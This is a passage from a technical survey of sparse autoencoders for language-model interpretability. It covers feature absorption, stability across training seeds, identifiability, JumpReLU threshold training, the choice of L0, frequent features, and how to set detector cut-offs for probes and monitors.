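A real model probably represents more concepts than any SAE has features, and most concepts are correlated with some others. Chanin and colleagues therefore expect some hedging in nearly every feature. They suspect this is one reason feature probes do worse than probes on raw activations, though they didn't test the link directly. Their results mean that no width avoids both problems, because narrowing a dictionary to reduce absorption increases hedging.

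### Is there one right dictionary?

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find the units a model really uses. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be broken into smaller ones). They tested whether SAE features were complete and atomic, mostly on GPT-2.

Researchers tested whether a smaller SAE was complete by adding features from a larger one to it. Some of these features closely resembled ones the smaller SAE already had, and adding them made the reconstruction worse because the same information was counted twice. Others resembled nothing in the smaller SAE, and adding them usually improved the reconstruction. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, since it had been missing the information in these features. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", while one with 768 features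 had nothing like it.

A "meta-SAE" is a second SAE trained on the decoder directions of a first one, to test whether the first one's features are atomic. A meta-SAE with 2,304 units, trained on an SAE with 49,152 features, used about four units to rebuild each direction. It broke an "Einstein" feature into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

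The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the features aren't simply sums of smaller ones. And an "Einstein" feature is fine for detecting mentions of Einstein. Leask and colleagues conclude that the right width depends on the task, and suggest trying several widths.

Uniqueness is easier to test, by training the same SAE twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. They paired the features of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

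TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, compared with only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Training for longer increased the overlap, while wider dictionaries and higher k reduced it. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model and found that about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

A feature with a good description won't necessarily reappear in another SAE. One feature fired on "the" and other common words in legal text, and its description scored 0.91 on a test like those in the previous section. Its closest match in the other SAE was a punctuation feature that scored 0.46.

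Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others. They compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's, and their dictionaries were smaller, with 16,384 features. About half the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of runs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer. The type of SAE also made a difference:

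| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The plain ReLU design was the most stable but reconstructed the activations worst. JumpReLU came close to TopK on reconstruction, with about a third as many unstable features. More training didn't remove the instability, and about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

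The unstable features were less important to the model. They fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many. The descriptions of unstable features were mostly about the surface of the text, and 39% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features. So a feature for a common, meaningful concept is more likely than average to reappear.

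Agreement between seeds also distinguishes trained models from random ones, which description scores can fail to do. Few SAE features reappeared from one seed to the next on a GPT-2 with random weights.

SAEs can share few features and still be about equally useful for probing. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on little data with one trained on 500 million activations. With one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features strictly matched the larger run's after 5 million activations, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet a probe on the single best feature was about as accurate at every training size. Two SAEs can therefore each have a good detector for a concept even if those detectors are different features. This is a problem for anyone who treats the feature as one of the model's own units, but not for someone who only wants a detector.

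### When can training recover the same features?

Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data can determine its parts. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give an example of how this fails. Suppose an activation takes one of two values, u or v, each half the time. It could come from two equally common concepts, one that always produces u and one that always produces v. It could also come from a concept A, present three-quarters of the time, that produces u two-thirds of the time and v otherwise, and a concept B, present the rest of the time, that always produces v. Under both accounts, u and v each occur half the time. But when the activation is v, the first account implies that the second concept is present, while under the other account A and B are equally likely.

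We can't choose between these accounts by collecting more data, because they predict the same data. Choosing requires assumptions, either about how often concepts occur or about how they produce activations. Squires and Ravikumar prove that, under certain conditions, the only ambiguity left comes from changes to the concepts that both sets of assumptions allow. If those changes only rename the concepts, the concepts are identifiable.

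*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows that two SAEs can learn the same dictionary and still activate different features on the same input. Suppose four decoder directions satisfy d₁ + d₂ = d₃ + d₄. An activation equal to this sum can be reconstructed without error from features 1 and 2 or from features 3 and 4, with the same L0. If one SAE uses the first pair and another uses the second, a probe that reads feature 1 would give opposite answers for the same activation.

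Nelson and colleagues prove that an SAE is nearly identifiable if it reconstructs activations well, has seen enough of them, keeps features that fire together distinct enough, and has features that occur in varied enough combinations. For distinctness, they require that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

where D is the matrix of decoder directions, δ is a small number, and z is any set of feature activations that uses only the features on in two actual examples. This rules out the case of the four directions if both pairs occur in the data. Setting features 1 and 2 to 1 and features 3 and 4 to −1 gives Dz = 0, although z itself is not zero.

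The variety condition requires that two examples sometimes share a given feature and no other. A strict hierarchy breaks this condition because any two uses of "short" also share "starts with S". A dictionary that activates a separate feature for each concept therefore can't meet the condition. A dictionary with absorption can, because its "starts with S" feature is off on "short". Identifiability in this sense means getting the same dictionary each time, and that dictionary may still contain absorption.

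### Concepts that are curves or surfaces

Some concepts have a more complicated shape than the single direction assumed so far. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, find that the days of the week form a loop in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, and that colours form a curved surface. (A manifold is, roughly, a smooth curve or surface, or a higher-dimensional equivalent.) These shapes seem to affect the model's predictions, which changed smoothly when the researchers moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday".

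An SAE can represent a loop, such as the days of the week, in two ways, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture and tiling. In capture, a few features whose directions span the plane in which the loop lies can together reconstruct every day by activating at different strengths. In tiling, each feature covers one stretch of the loop, such as the weekend. No single feature then represents the day of the week, and a feature that looks like "Tuesday" may also cover part of Monday.

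On artificial data made of known shapes, how well an SAE captured a shape depended on how many features could fire at once. Capture worked best with about four. With fewer, a shape was split across unrelated groups of features, and with many more, redundant features fired at every point and each became less specific. SAEs on real activations showed a fragmented mix of capture and tiling.

Curved concepts could explain much of the disagreement between seeds, because tiles can start anywhere on a loop and many sets of directions cover the same plane. Consistent with this, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features occupied a smaller part of the activation space than stable ones, and largely the same part in every run, even though the individual features differed. They reproduced the effect with 100 artificial directions, 20 of which lay in one plane. SAEs found the other 80 almost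 every time, but a feature learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. They caution that this shows only one way instability can arise.

Features that split a concept can sometimes be grouped back together. Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by which ones tend to fire together and which tend not to. On the artificial data, the groups matched the true shapes without any labels. Similar decoder directions alone were not always enough to find the groups. Bhalla and colleagues consider grouping unreliable on real models, because many features take part in more than one concept, but they think it is the best option until better methods exist. For a probe, the natural unit for a curved concept is therefore a group of features.

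SAEs also fragment concepts across the parts of an input. Image models divide a picture into patches and compute an activation for each. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that an SAE's loss treats every patch separately, so shuffling the patches doesn't change the loss. The loss therefore doesn't reward a feature for covering a whole object, and a staircase feature may fail to activate on some patches in the middle of the staircase. SAEs for language models usually treat tokens separately too.

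Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits each patch's features into a smooth part and a local part, and penalises differences between the smooth parts of neighbouring patches. It recovered known concepts better than ordinary SAEs in 288 of 300 artificial settings, and its features matched concepts better on the image model DINOv2. However, it reconstructed fine detail less accurately.

### What newer designs repair

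The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. It divides its features into nested levels, and each level has to reconstruct the activation without the features outside it. The levels in Chanin and colleagues' experiments contained the first 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 features. The loss adds up the errors of all the levels:

loss = Σ βₘ (‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λSₘ)

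Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features, Sₘ is their sparsity penalty and βₘ is the weight of that level. An ordinary Matryoshka SAE sets every β to 1.

General concepts tend to end up in the inner levels. Suppose "starts with S" is in the innermost level and "short" is further out. If the "starts with S" feature doesn't activate on "short", the innermost level's error rises because it can't use the "short" feature to compensate. This removes most of the incentive for absorption. But the innermost level hedges because it is in effect a very narrow SAE.

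Absorption subtracts the specific concept from the general feature's encoder, and hedging adds it, so the two can partly cancel. In an artificial case with one general concept and three specific ones, giving the inner level a weight (β) of 0.25 produced nearly perfect features. On Gemma-2-2B, the best setting for one-feature and few-feature probes gave each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next level out. This setting beat both the ordinary Matryoshka design and an SAE without levels. But a single weight can't cancel the effects for every feature, because the right balance depends on how often the particular concepts occur together.

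Other SAEs are designed to learn more consistent features across training runs. Nelson and colleagues modify a TopK SAE so that features can take negative values and features that fire together stay distinct. Their SAE was more stable than a standard TopK SAE and reconstructed activations better.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, remove the encoder. An ordinary encoder calculates every feature's activation in one step, and often doesn't find the best activations for its dictionary. They showed this by keeping a trained ReLU SAE's dictionary fixed and searching for the best activations for each example. On artificial data with about 3,000 known directions, the search raised the activations' correlation with the true values from 0.83 to 0.98. With 12,000 directions, the dictionary itself was wrong and the search hardly helped.

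They therefore run the search throughout training and penalise features that fire together and have very similar directions. This method, a form of sparse coding, recovered the true directions and activations almost perfectly in all 16 of their artificial settings, including those where ordinary SAEs failed. On real language and image models, agreement between seeds was 17.6% higher for the dictionary and 35.9% higher for the activations than the average of six SAE designs, including Matryoshka.

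In these artificial settings, each direction occurred independently of the others, which leaves out the main cause of absorption. The search also uses an L1 penalty, which should still be lower when one merged feature rebuilds "short" than when two separate features do. Higher agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that a "starts with S" feature would fire on every S word. The method is also slower in a monitor, because it has to run a search for every token, while an ordinary SAE needs a single step.

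## How does the JumpReLU threshold decide that a feature is on?

JumpReLU SAEs, such as those in Gemma Scope, turn a feature on when its pre-activation exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, whereas a plain SAE only requires the pre-activation to be positive. A feature probe on a JumpReLU SAE therefore receives a zero for any feature whose pre-activation is below the threshold, even if only slightly.

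### Why ReLU was not enough

Suppose a "French" feature has a pre-activation of 2.0 on a French text, 0.6 on an English text with a few French words, and 0.3 on a purely English text. The 0.3 comes from an unrelated direction that overlaps with the feature's encoder weights. With ReLU, the feature is on for all three texts. Training can turn it off for the purely English text by lowering the encoder bias, but this also lowers the other two values.

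The L1 penalty trains the SAE to shrink large feature values as well as small ones. Let z be the value that would perfectly reconstruct the feature's part of the activation, and f the value the SAE uses. The feature's share of the loss is (z − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = z − λ/2, or at 0 if that is negative. With λ = 1, the best f is 0.5 below z, so a value of 0.3 is removed, but a value of 2.0 also shrinks to 1.5.

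Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues measured this shrinkage in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Reconstructions from SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were systematically too small, and the shrinkage got worse as λ increased. Scaling the activations back up afterwards doesn't fully fix this, because the penalty also distorts the directions the SAE learns.

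The Gated SAE computes two numbers for each feature. If u is the dot product of the feature's encoder weights with the activation, then u + b₁ determines whether the feature is on, and eʳu + b₂ determines how strongly (r, b₁ and b₂ are learned). The sparsity penalty applies only to the first number. This removed the shrinkage, and the Gated SAE needed about half as many active features for similar reconstruction quality, but each training step took 50% more computation.

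The first number, u + b₁, is positive exactly when the second number, eʳu + b₂, exceeds b₂ − eʳb₁. A Gated SAE is therefore equivalent to one pre-activation with a threshold, and learning the threshold directly is simpler.

### The JumpReLU function and its loss

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, did this. Their SAE has the usual encoder and decoder, but each feature has a firing threshold θ:

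f = z if z > θ, and f = 0 otherwise

where z is now the feature's pre-activation. The loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features that are on)

The penalty is a flat charge of λ for each active feature, so the SAE gains nothing by shrinking a feature that is already on. Here is what each rule does to the "French" feature, with λ = 1 for the L1 penalty and θ = 0.5 for JumpReLU:

| Text | Pre-activation | Plain ReLU | ReLU after L1 shrinkage | JumpReLU |
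|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| English with some French words | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| English | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

### How training finds the threshold

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if a parameter moved slightly, then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. This fails for the threshold θ, because moving it from 0.500 to 0.501 has no effect on a token whose pre-activation is 0.6 or 0.3. The gradient for almost any single token is zero, so θ would never move.

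The average loss over all tokens does change, because a few tokens have pre-activations between 0.500 and 0.501. Raising the threshold turns the feature off on those tokens. Each one saves λ and adds some reconstruction error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that the gradient of the expected loss is

dE[loss]/dθ = (E[I | z = θ] − λ) × p(θ)

where p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold and I = 2θ d · (x − x̂) is the reconstruction error added by dropping a borderline feature with decoder direction d. (The reconstruction x̂ counts the borderline feature as half on.) If I averages 0.4 on borderline tokens and λ is 0.25, dropping the feature costs more than it saves, so training lowers θ. The threshold settles where the two are equal.

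Hardly any token in a training batch will lie exactly on the threshold, so the method uses those in a window of width ε around it:

gradient ≈ (1/Nε) Σ (I − λ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the batch, and the sum runs over the tokens whose pre-activations are within ε/2 of θ. The SAE computes its output with the real jump, but training uses gradients computed as if the jump had a slope inside that window. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that this method, called straight-through estimation, gives exactly the estimate above.

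A very narrow window around the threshold catches few tokens, so the gradient estimate is noisy. Widening it too far biases the estimate by including tokens that aren't close to the threshold. "Jumping Ahead: Improving Reconstruction Fidelity with JumpReLU Sparse Autoencoders" used a window width of ε = 0.001, after scaling the activations to have a mean squared length of 1, and found that windows of other shapes worked about as well. In this method, the sparsity penalty acts only on the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder weights learn only from the reconstruction error.

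### The simplest case: θ = √λ

Take an activation that contains only one feature, x = zd, where d has length 1, and suppose the encoder reads z exactly. If the feature is off, the SAE reconstructs nothing and the squared error is z². If it's on, the error is zero but the SAE pays λ. Turning it on is therefore worthwhile when

z² > λ, which means z > √λ

so the best threshold is θ = √λ. The gradient formula gives the same answer. With the feature counted as half on, x − x̂ is θd/2 at the threshold, so I = 2θ × θ/2 = θ², which equals λ when θ = √λ. A charge of 0.25 gives the threshold of 0.5 in the table, and a charge of 0.49 would give 0.7.

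### What noise and overlap change

In a real SAE, the pre-activation doesn't match exactly what the reconstruction needs. Let m be the amount still missing along the feature's direction after all the other active features have contributed. Turning the feature on at strength z reduces the squared error by 2zm − z², so it pays only if

2zm − z² > λ

When a feature has activation z and the reconstruction is missing an amount m, turning the feature on reduces the squared error by 2zm − z². If z = m, the reduction is z², which exceeds the penalty λ when z is above √λ. But if noise makes z 0.6 when only 0.4 is missing, the reduction is 0.48 − 0.36 = 0.12. This is less than the penalty of 0.25, even though z is above √λ = 0.5.

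The threshold can't respond to m, only to z, so training has to go by the average. If tokens with a pre-activation of θ are missing aθ on average, the two sides balance at

θ = √(λ / (2a − 1))

With λ = 0.25, the threshold θ is 0.5 when readings are perfectly accurate (a = 1) and 0.71 when a = 0.75. If a is 0.5 or less, turning on a borderline feature doesn't reduce the error, so training keeps raising θ until it reaches more reliable pre-activations. Other things being equal, a rare concept should end up with a higher threshold than a common one, because more of its borderline readings are false alarms.

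Overlap between directions can also turn a feature on for the wrong concept. Suppose the dictionary has no feature for Italian, and the model's direction for Italian has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the "French" direction. For an Italian text with a strength of 2, the reconstruction is then missing 0.8 along the "French" direction. Turning on the "French" feature at 0.8 removes 0.64 of squared error and adds a penalty of 0.25, so it lowers the loss. If the dictionary has an Italian feature and it's on, nothing is missing and "French" should stay off. Training can keep it off by raising its threshold or adjusting its encoder to subtract the Italian direction.

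The formula √λ explains what θ responds to, but it's a poor guide to the values in a trained SAE. A larger λ means fewer active features, so the formula predicts that SAEs with a high L0 will have low thresholds. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the opposite on Gemma-2-2B, where the average threshold rose with L0. The encoder's constants rose too, and they suggest that the higher thresholds may partly offset this. (They also used a later training recipe with a different penalty.)

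### What being "on" means

The threshold is the point at which including the feature improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty λ. The loss has no term for whether a person would say the text contains French. The feature's pre-activation on the English text with a few French words is 0.6, so with the same language model, the feature is on if λ is 0.25 and off if λ is 0.49.

The sparsity penalty is also the same for every active feature. A concept that is obvious to a reader but makes up a small part of the activation can fall below its threshold, while a formatting detail that makes up a large part easily exceeds its own. In safety monitoring, the feature for a harmful request could stay off this way when the request is one clause of a long prompt.

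Builders often choose the number of active features and let training adjust the penalty for each one. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give a version of the loss for this, which replaces the fixed penalty per active feature with λ(L0/target − 1)². He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained JumpReLU SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with targets of 80 and 160. The target helps determine whether a borderline text counts as French, but builders usually choose it with reconstruction in mind. Finding the best cut-off for detecting French would require labelled examples.

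### Other ways to choose the active features

The main alternatives differ in what a pre-activation has to beat:

| Design | A feature is on if | Features on per token |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | its pre-activation exceeds its own threshold | varies |
| Gated | its gate is positive (equivalent to its own threshold) | varies |
| TopK | it is among the k largest for this token | k |
| BatchTopK, in training | it is among the n × k largest in a batch of n tokens | varies, k on average |
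| BatchTopK, in use | it exceeds one threshold shared by all features | varies |

With TopK, whether a feature is on depends partly on the other features. If k = 2 and a token's pre-activations are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the feature at 0.6 is off. The same feature is on for a token with pre-activations of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, even though its own pre-activation is still 0.6. The value a probe reads from this feature therefore depends partly on how strongly the text activates other features.

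Unlike TopK, BatchTopK lets a complicated token use more features than a simple one. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes TopK as setting a separate sparsity penalty weight for each token, and BatchTopK as setting one for the whole batch. If BatchTopK were still applied after training, a token's features would depend on the other texts in its batch. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) therefore records the smallest activation kept in each of several batches and uses the average as a fixed threshold. The result is a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold θ for all features.

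An advantage of fixing the number of active features is that the L0 can't drift. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added noise to the pre-activations of several SAE designs. The JumpReLU SAEs had a target L0 of 256, but at the two noisiest settings their L0 was only 122 and 203, because the noise pushed pre-activations below the thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. At another setting the L0 was 30% too high. The TopK and BatchTopK SAEs stayed at their set values by construction.

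The newer SAE designs reconstruct activations about equally well. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with about 131,000 features on Gemma-2-9B. At a given L0, JumpReLU was consistently better than Gated and at least as good as TopK. BatchTopK beat TopK on Gemma-2-2B. It also reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU, but putting the reconstructions back into the model harmed its predictions less with BatchTopK than with JumpReLU only when k was 16.

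The type of threshold made little difference to how interpretable the features looked. Five raters judged 405 features from the JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs and rated none of the three clearly more interpretable than the others. Automated scores also differed only slightly.

### Anthropic's recipe

The original JumpReLU method can be sensitive to its settings. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial activations, got it to work well after raising both the initial threshold and ε from the original experiments' 0.001 to 1.0, and automatically adjusting the penalty to reach a chosen L0.

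In January 2025, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, described how Anthropic trains JumpReLU SAEs. The recipe makes several changes:

- **Gradients for all parameters.** The pretend slope at the threshold also trains the encoder weights and constants, so they can adjust together with θ.
- **A smoother penalty.** The flat charge becomes λ Σ tanh(4 fᵢ‖dᵢ‖), where ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the feature's decoder direction. If this length is 1, an activation of 0.1 costs 0.38λ, one of 0.5 costs 0.96λ and one of 2 costs almost exactly λ. Strong activations therefore pay a nearly flat charge and hardly shrink, while weak ones feel a push towards zero.
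- **A small penalty for being off.** Each inactive feature pays an amount that grows with its threshold and decoder length. This gives features that never fire a gradient that can bring them back into use.
- **A gradual start.** λ begins at zero and rises in a straight line over the whole of training. The encoder's constants start at values that turn on roughly 10,000 features per token.

The recipe sets ε to 2 on a different scale, where activations of n numbers have an average length of √n. For Gemma-2-9B, where n is 3,584, this is equivalent to about 0.033 on the original scale, which makes the window about 33 times as wide as the original. More tokens then contribute to each estimate, but some of them are further from the threshold.

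Conerly and colleagues had not tested each of these choices separately, and their post gave no benchmark results for the recipe. They asked readers to treat it like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later tested the recipe on artificial activations in which 11 of 50 known concepts were present on average. The SAE's L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of λ, which is useful because nobody knows the right L0 for a real model.

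### What happens when L0 is wrong

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with too few active features learns the wrong directions even when its dictionary has room for every concept. Researchers have usually chosen L0 by preference, lowering it for a simpler description or raising it for a more accurate reconstruction.

Suppose concept A occurs alone on 40% of tokens and together with concept B on another 40%, each with strength 1, and the SAE may turn on only one feature per token. If it uses a feature that points along A, the squared error is 0 on the first group and 1 on the second, or 0.4 on average over all tokens. A feature that points along 0.6A + 0.4B has an error of 0.31 on the first group and 0.08 on the second, which lowers the average to 0.15. Mixing the concepts in this way resembles hedging, but it results from a limit on active features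 rather than a shortage of dictionary entries.

They prove that whenever more concepts are present than the SAE can turn on, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so training moves away from it. The proof assumes perpendicular concepts and an encoder that copies the decoder's directions. In one test, an average of two out of five concepts were present at a time, and the researchers started an SAE at the correct dictionary with an L0 of 1.8. When one concept tended to occur with the others, training still mixed some of it into their features. When it tended not to occur with them, training mixed in a negative amount. There was no mixing when the concepts were uncorrelated.

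In the larger test, with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every concept correctly. With an L0 of 5, every feature mixed concepts. With an L0 of 18, some features were mixed but many were still correct. The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Choosing between them by reconstruction error would therefore have meant picking the wrong dictionary. This weakens comparisons of reconstruction at equal L0, which are a large part of the case for JumpReLU over its alternatives.

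The damage was also hard to undo. When training started with an L0 of 2 and raised it to 11, many features stayed wrong. The SAE did find the correct features when L0 started at 20 and came down to 11. Anthropic increases λ gradually, so its training starts with many features on, which is the safer direction.

In real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for mixing by measuring how similar an SAE's decoder directions were to one another, since features that contain part of the same concept point in more similar directions. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the similarity jumped when L0 fell below about 200, and probes on a few features worked best near that L0. They estimated that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B was 200 to 250, but most of the public SAEs they looked up, across various models, had an L0 below 100.

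The figure of 200 is less certain than the result on artificial data. The similarity measure sometimes barely changed over a wide range of values, and the paper recommends it mainly for ruling out those that are clearly too low. Still, the agreement with probing results is encouraging, because the probes relied on human labels that were not used to train the SAEs.

One threshold for all features may also be too high for some and too low for others. Some features of a BatchTopK SAE seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs performed much better than BatchTopK SAEs in probing at high L0, and their thresholds varied more across features as L0 rose. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that separate thresholds let each feature stay near its own best cut-off, though they didn't test this by forcing the thresholds to be equal.

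### Features that fire on many tokens

Even in a sparse dictionary, a few features are on very often. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of features fired on more than 10% of tokens. That is at most 79 of 131,000 features, but 79 such features would add about 8 or more to L0. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more of these frequently active features than Gated SAEs did.

A flat charge does little to prevent them. Smith and colleagues point out that average L0 is just the sum of all the features' firing frequencies, so their analysis treats the penalty as indifferent to how firing is spread out. One feature that fires on half of all tokens costs the same as 500 features that each fire on one token in a thousand. They tried a penalty that also grows with the square of the frequency:

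penalty = λ Σ pᵢ(1 + pᵢ/p₀)

where pᵢ is how often feature i fires and p₀ sets the frequency at which the extra charge starts to matter. With p₀ = 0.1, the feature that fires half the time costs 3λ instead of 0.5λ, while the 500 rare features together still cost only about 0.5λ.

This removed nearly all the very frequent features and made reconstruction slightly worse. Interpretability scores weighted by frequency tended to improve. But Smith and colleagues were unsure whether this was progress, since training might have split each frequent feature into several rarer ones that were just as hard to understand. They hadn't tested the new SAEs on probing.

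Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that such penalties remove real features. They removed all the directions used by an SAE's frequent features from the activations of a late layer of Gemma-2-2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer frequent features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of rarer features, the new SAE learned frequent features again. If frequent features were only an accident of training, they should have reappeared in both cases.

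Many frequent features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that a feature can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that varies in both directions. The pattern was strongest for the most frequent features, in both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. Gao and colleagues had earlier seen such pairs in GPT-2 and made a more complicated guess, that they were a failure of training, with one feature cancelling false activations of the other.

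Some of these quantities are easy to name. Gao and colleagues found that the two most frequent features in their GPT-2 SAEs were always the same, with one stronger later in the text and the other stronger earlier. Sun and colleagues also found features that track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, the first letter of the *next* token, and how uncertain the model's prediction was.

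Other features would be misleading in a probe. One pair seemed to separate "casino facts" from "looking for a buyer" in one text, and "healthcare" from "press conference" in another. The researchers pushed the model's activations along such pairs and used a language model to judge which feature's example texts the output resembled. For 11 of the best pairs, the judge couldn't match the output to either feature in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53–80% when they came from other texts. Such a feature may be useful to the model, but it doesn't detect a fixed concept.

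The retraining experiment is good evidence that frequent features reflect something in the activations. It's weaker evidence that each one is a unit the model uses, because several frequent features could together cover the right directions without any one of them matching a single quantity. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this, and could explain fewer than half of the frequent features. Some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of rarer concepts, in which case a penalty would be appropriate for only some of the frequent features.

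A firing threshold is a poor fit for quantities like position. Every token has some position in its sentence, so there's no natural point at which a position feature should turn on. When Sun and colleagues looked for position features, they ignored the thresholds and measured how far each activation extended along the feature's decoder direction, because the direction could encode position even on tokens where the feature was off.

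## Where should the cut-off lie when a feature is used as a detector?

A feature used as a detector has two cut-offs. SAE training sets the firing threshold θ by trading reconstruction error against sparsity. The person who builds the detector sets the decision threshold, using labelled examples and a judgement of how bad false positives and false negatives are. Treating "the feature is on" as "the concept is present" uses the firing threshold as the decision threshold, and the two match only by chance.

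### One feature, two thresholds

Suppose a feature's pre-activation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is 0 when the concept is absent and 3 when it is present, and the threshold θ is 2. The feature then misses about 16% of positives and fires on about 2.3% of negatives.

Signal-detection theory, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to the question of when language models should act, describes such a detector with two numbers:

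d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here H is the share of positives detected, F is the share of negatives flagged, and z converts a share into standard deviations. In the example, z(H) is 1 and z(F) is −2, so d′ = 3 and c = 0.5. The distance between the two distributions is d′, and c is how far the cut-off lies above their midpoint. Moving the cut-off changes c but not d′.

The best cut-off depends on the costs. Lowering it slightly catches some more positives and flags some more negatives, and the two effects balance at

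t = 1.5 + (ln r) / 3

where r is (negatives × cost of a false alarm) / (positives × cost of a miss). The firing threshold of 2 is best only when r is about 4.5. If one text in 100 contains the concept, a miss would have to cost about 22 times as much as a false alarm. If both errors cost the same, the best cut-off is 3.0, and if a miss costs 1,000 times as much, it's 0.7.

| Cut-off | Positives detected | Negatives flagged |
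|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 97.7% | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| 2.0 (θ) | 84.1% | 2.3% |
| 2.33 | 75% | 1% |
| 3.09 | 46% | 0.1% |

A builder can apply any cut-off of 2.0 or higher to the feature's activation. For the cut-offs in the first two rows, the builder needs the pre-activation, because the activation is zero whenever the pre-activation is below θ.

### What the zeros cost

Those zeros also lower the AUC, from about 0.98 on pre-activations to about 0.92 after the threshold. When a random positive is paired with a random negative, the feature is on only for the positive in 82.2% of pairs, which is the right order, and only for the negative in 0.4%. It is off for both in 15.5% of pairs, and each such tie counts as half. It is on for both in the remaining 1.9%, where the positive usually has the higher activation. Recording only whether the feature is on, not how strongly, lowers the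 AUC a little further, to 0.91.

This loss doesn't matter for every detector. A monitor with a 1% limit on false positives needs a cut-off of 2.33, which is above the firing threshold θ. The threshold only removes information about values that already fall below the cut-off, so the monitor detects 75% of positives with or without it.

A feature activation of zero can also arise in different ways. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) distinguishes a feature whose direction is roughly perpendicular to the activation, so that its pre-activation is near zero, from one that the activation suppresses, so that its pre-activation is clearly negative. A probe on feature activations receives zero in both cases, and also when the pre-activation is just below the threshold θ, so it can't distinguish the three.

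*SynthSAEBench* measured how well features detect concepts at their own thresholds, using artificial activations where the true concepts are known. It treated each feature as a detector for the concept closest to its direction. The best SAE design reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression on the activations reached 0.974. Raising an SAE's L0 increased recall and reduced precision, as lowering the thresholds would, but no L0 matched logistic regression's F1. The cut-off is probably not the only cause of this difference, because the SAEs had 4,096 features for 16,384 concepts and so had to mix some of them. But changing L0 affects all the features at once, so the test doesn't show how well each would do with its own best cut-off.

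### Many tokens give many chances to be wrong

A feature produces a value for every token, but a monitor usually has to decide about a whole text. If a feature fires wrongly on 0.1% of tokens and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false firing in 1,000 tokens is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

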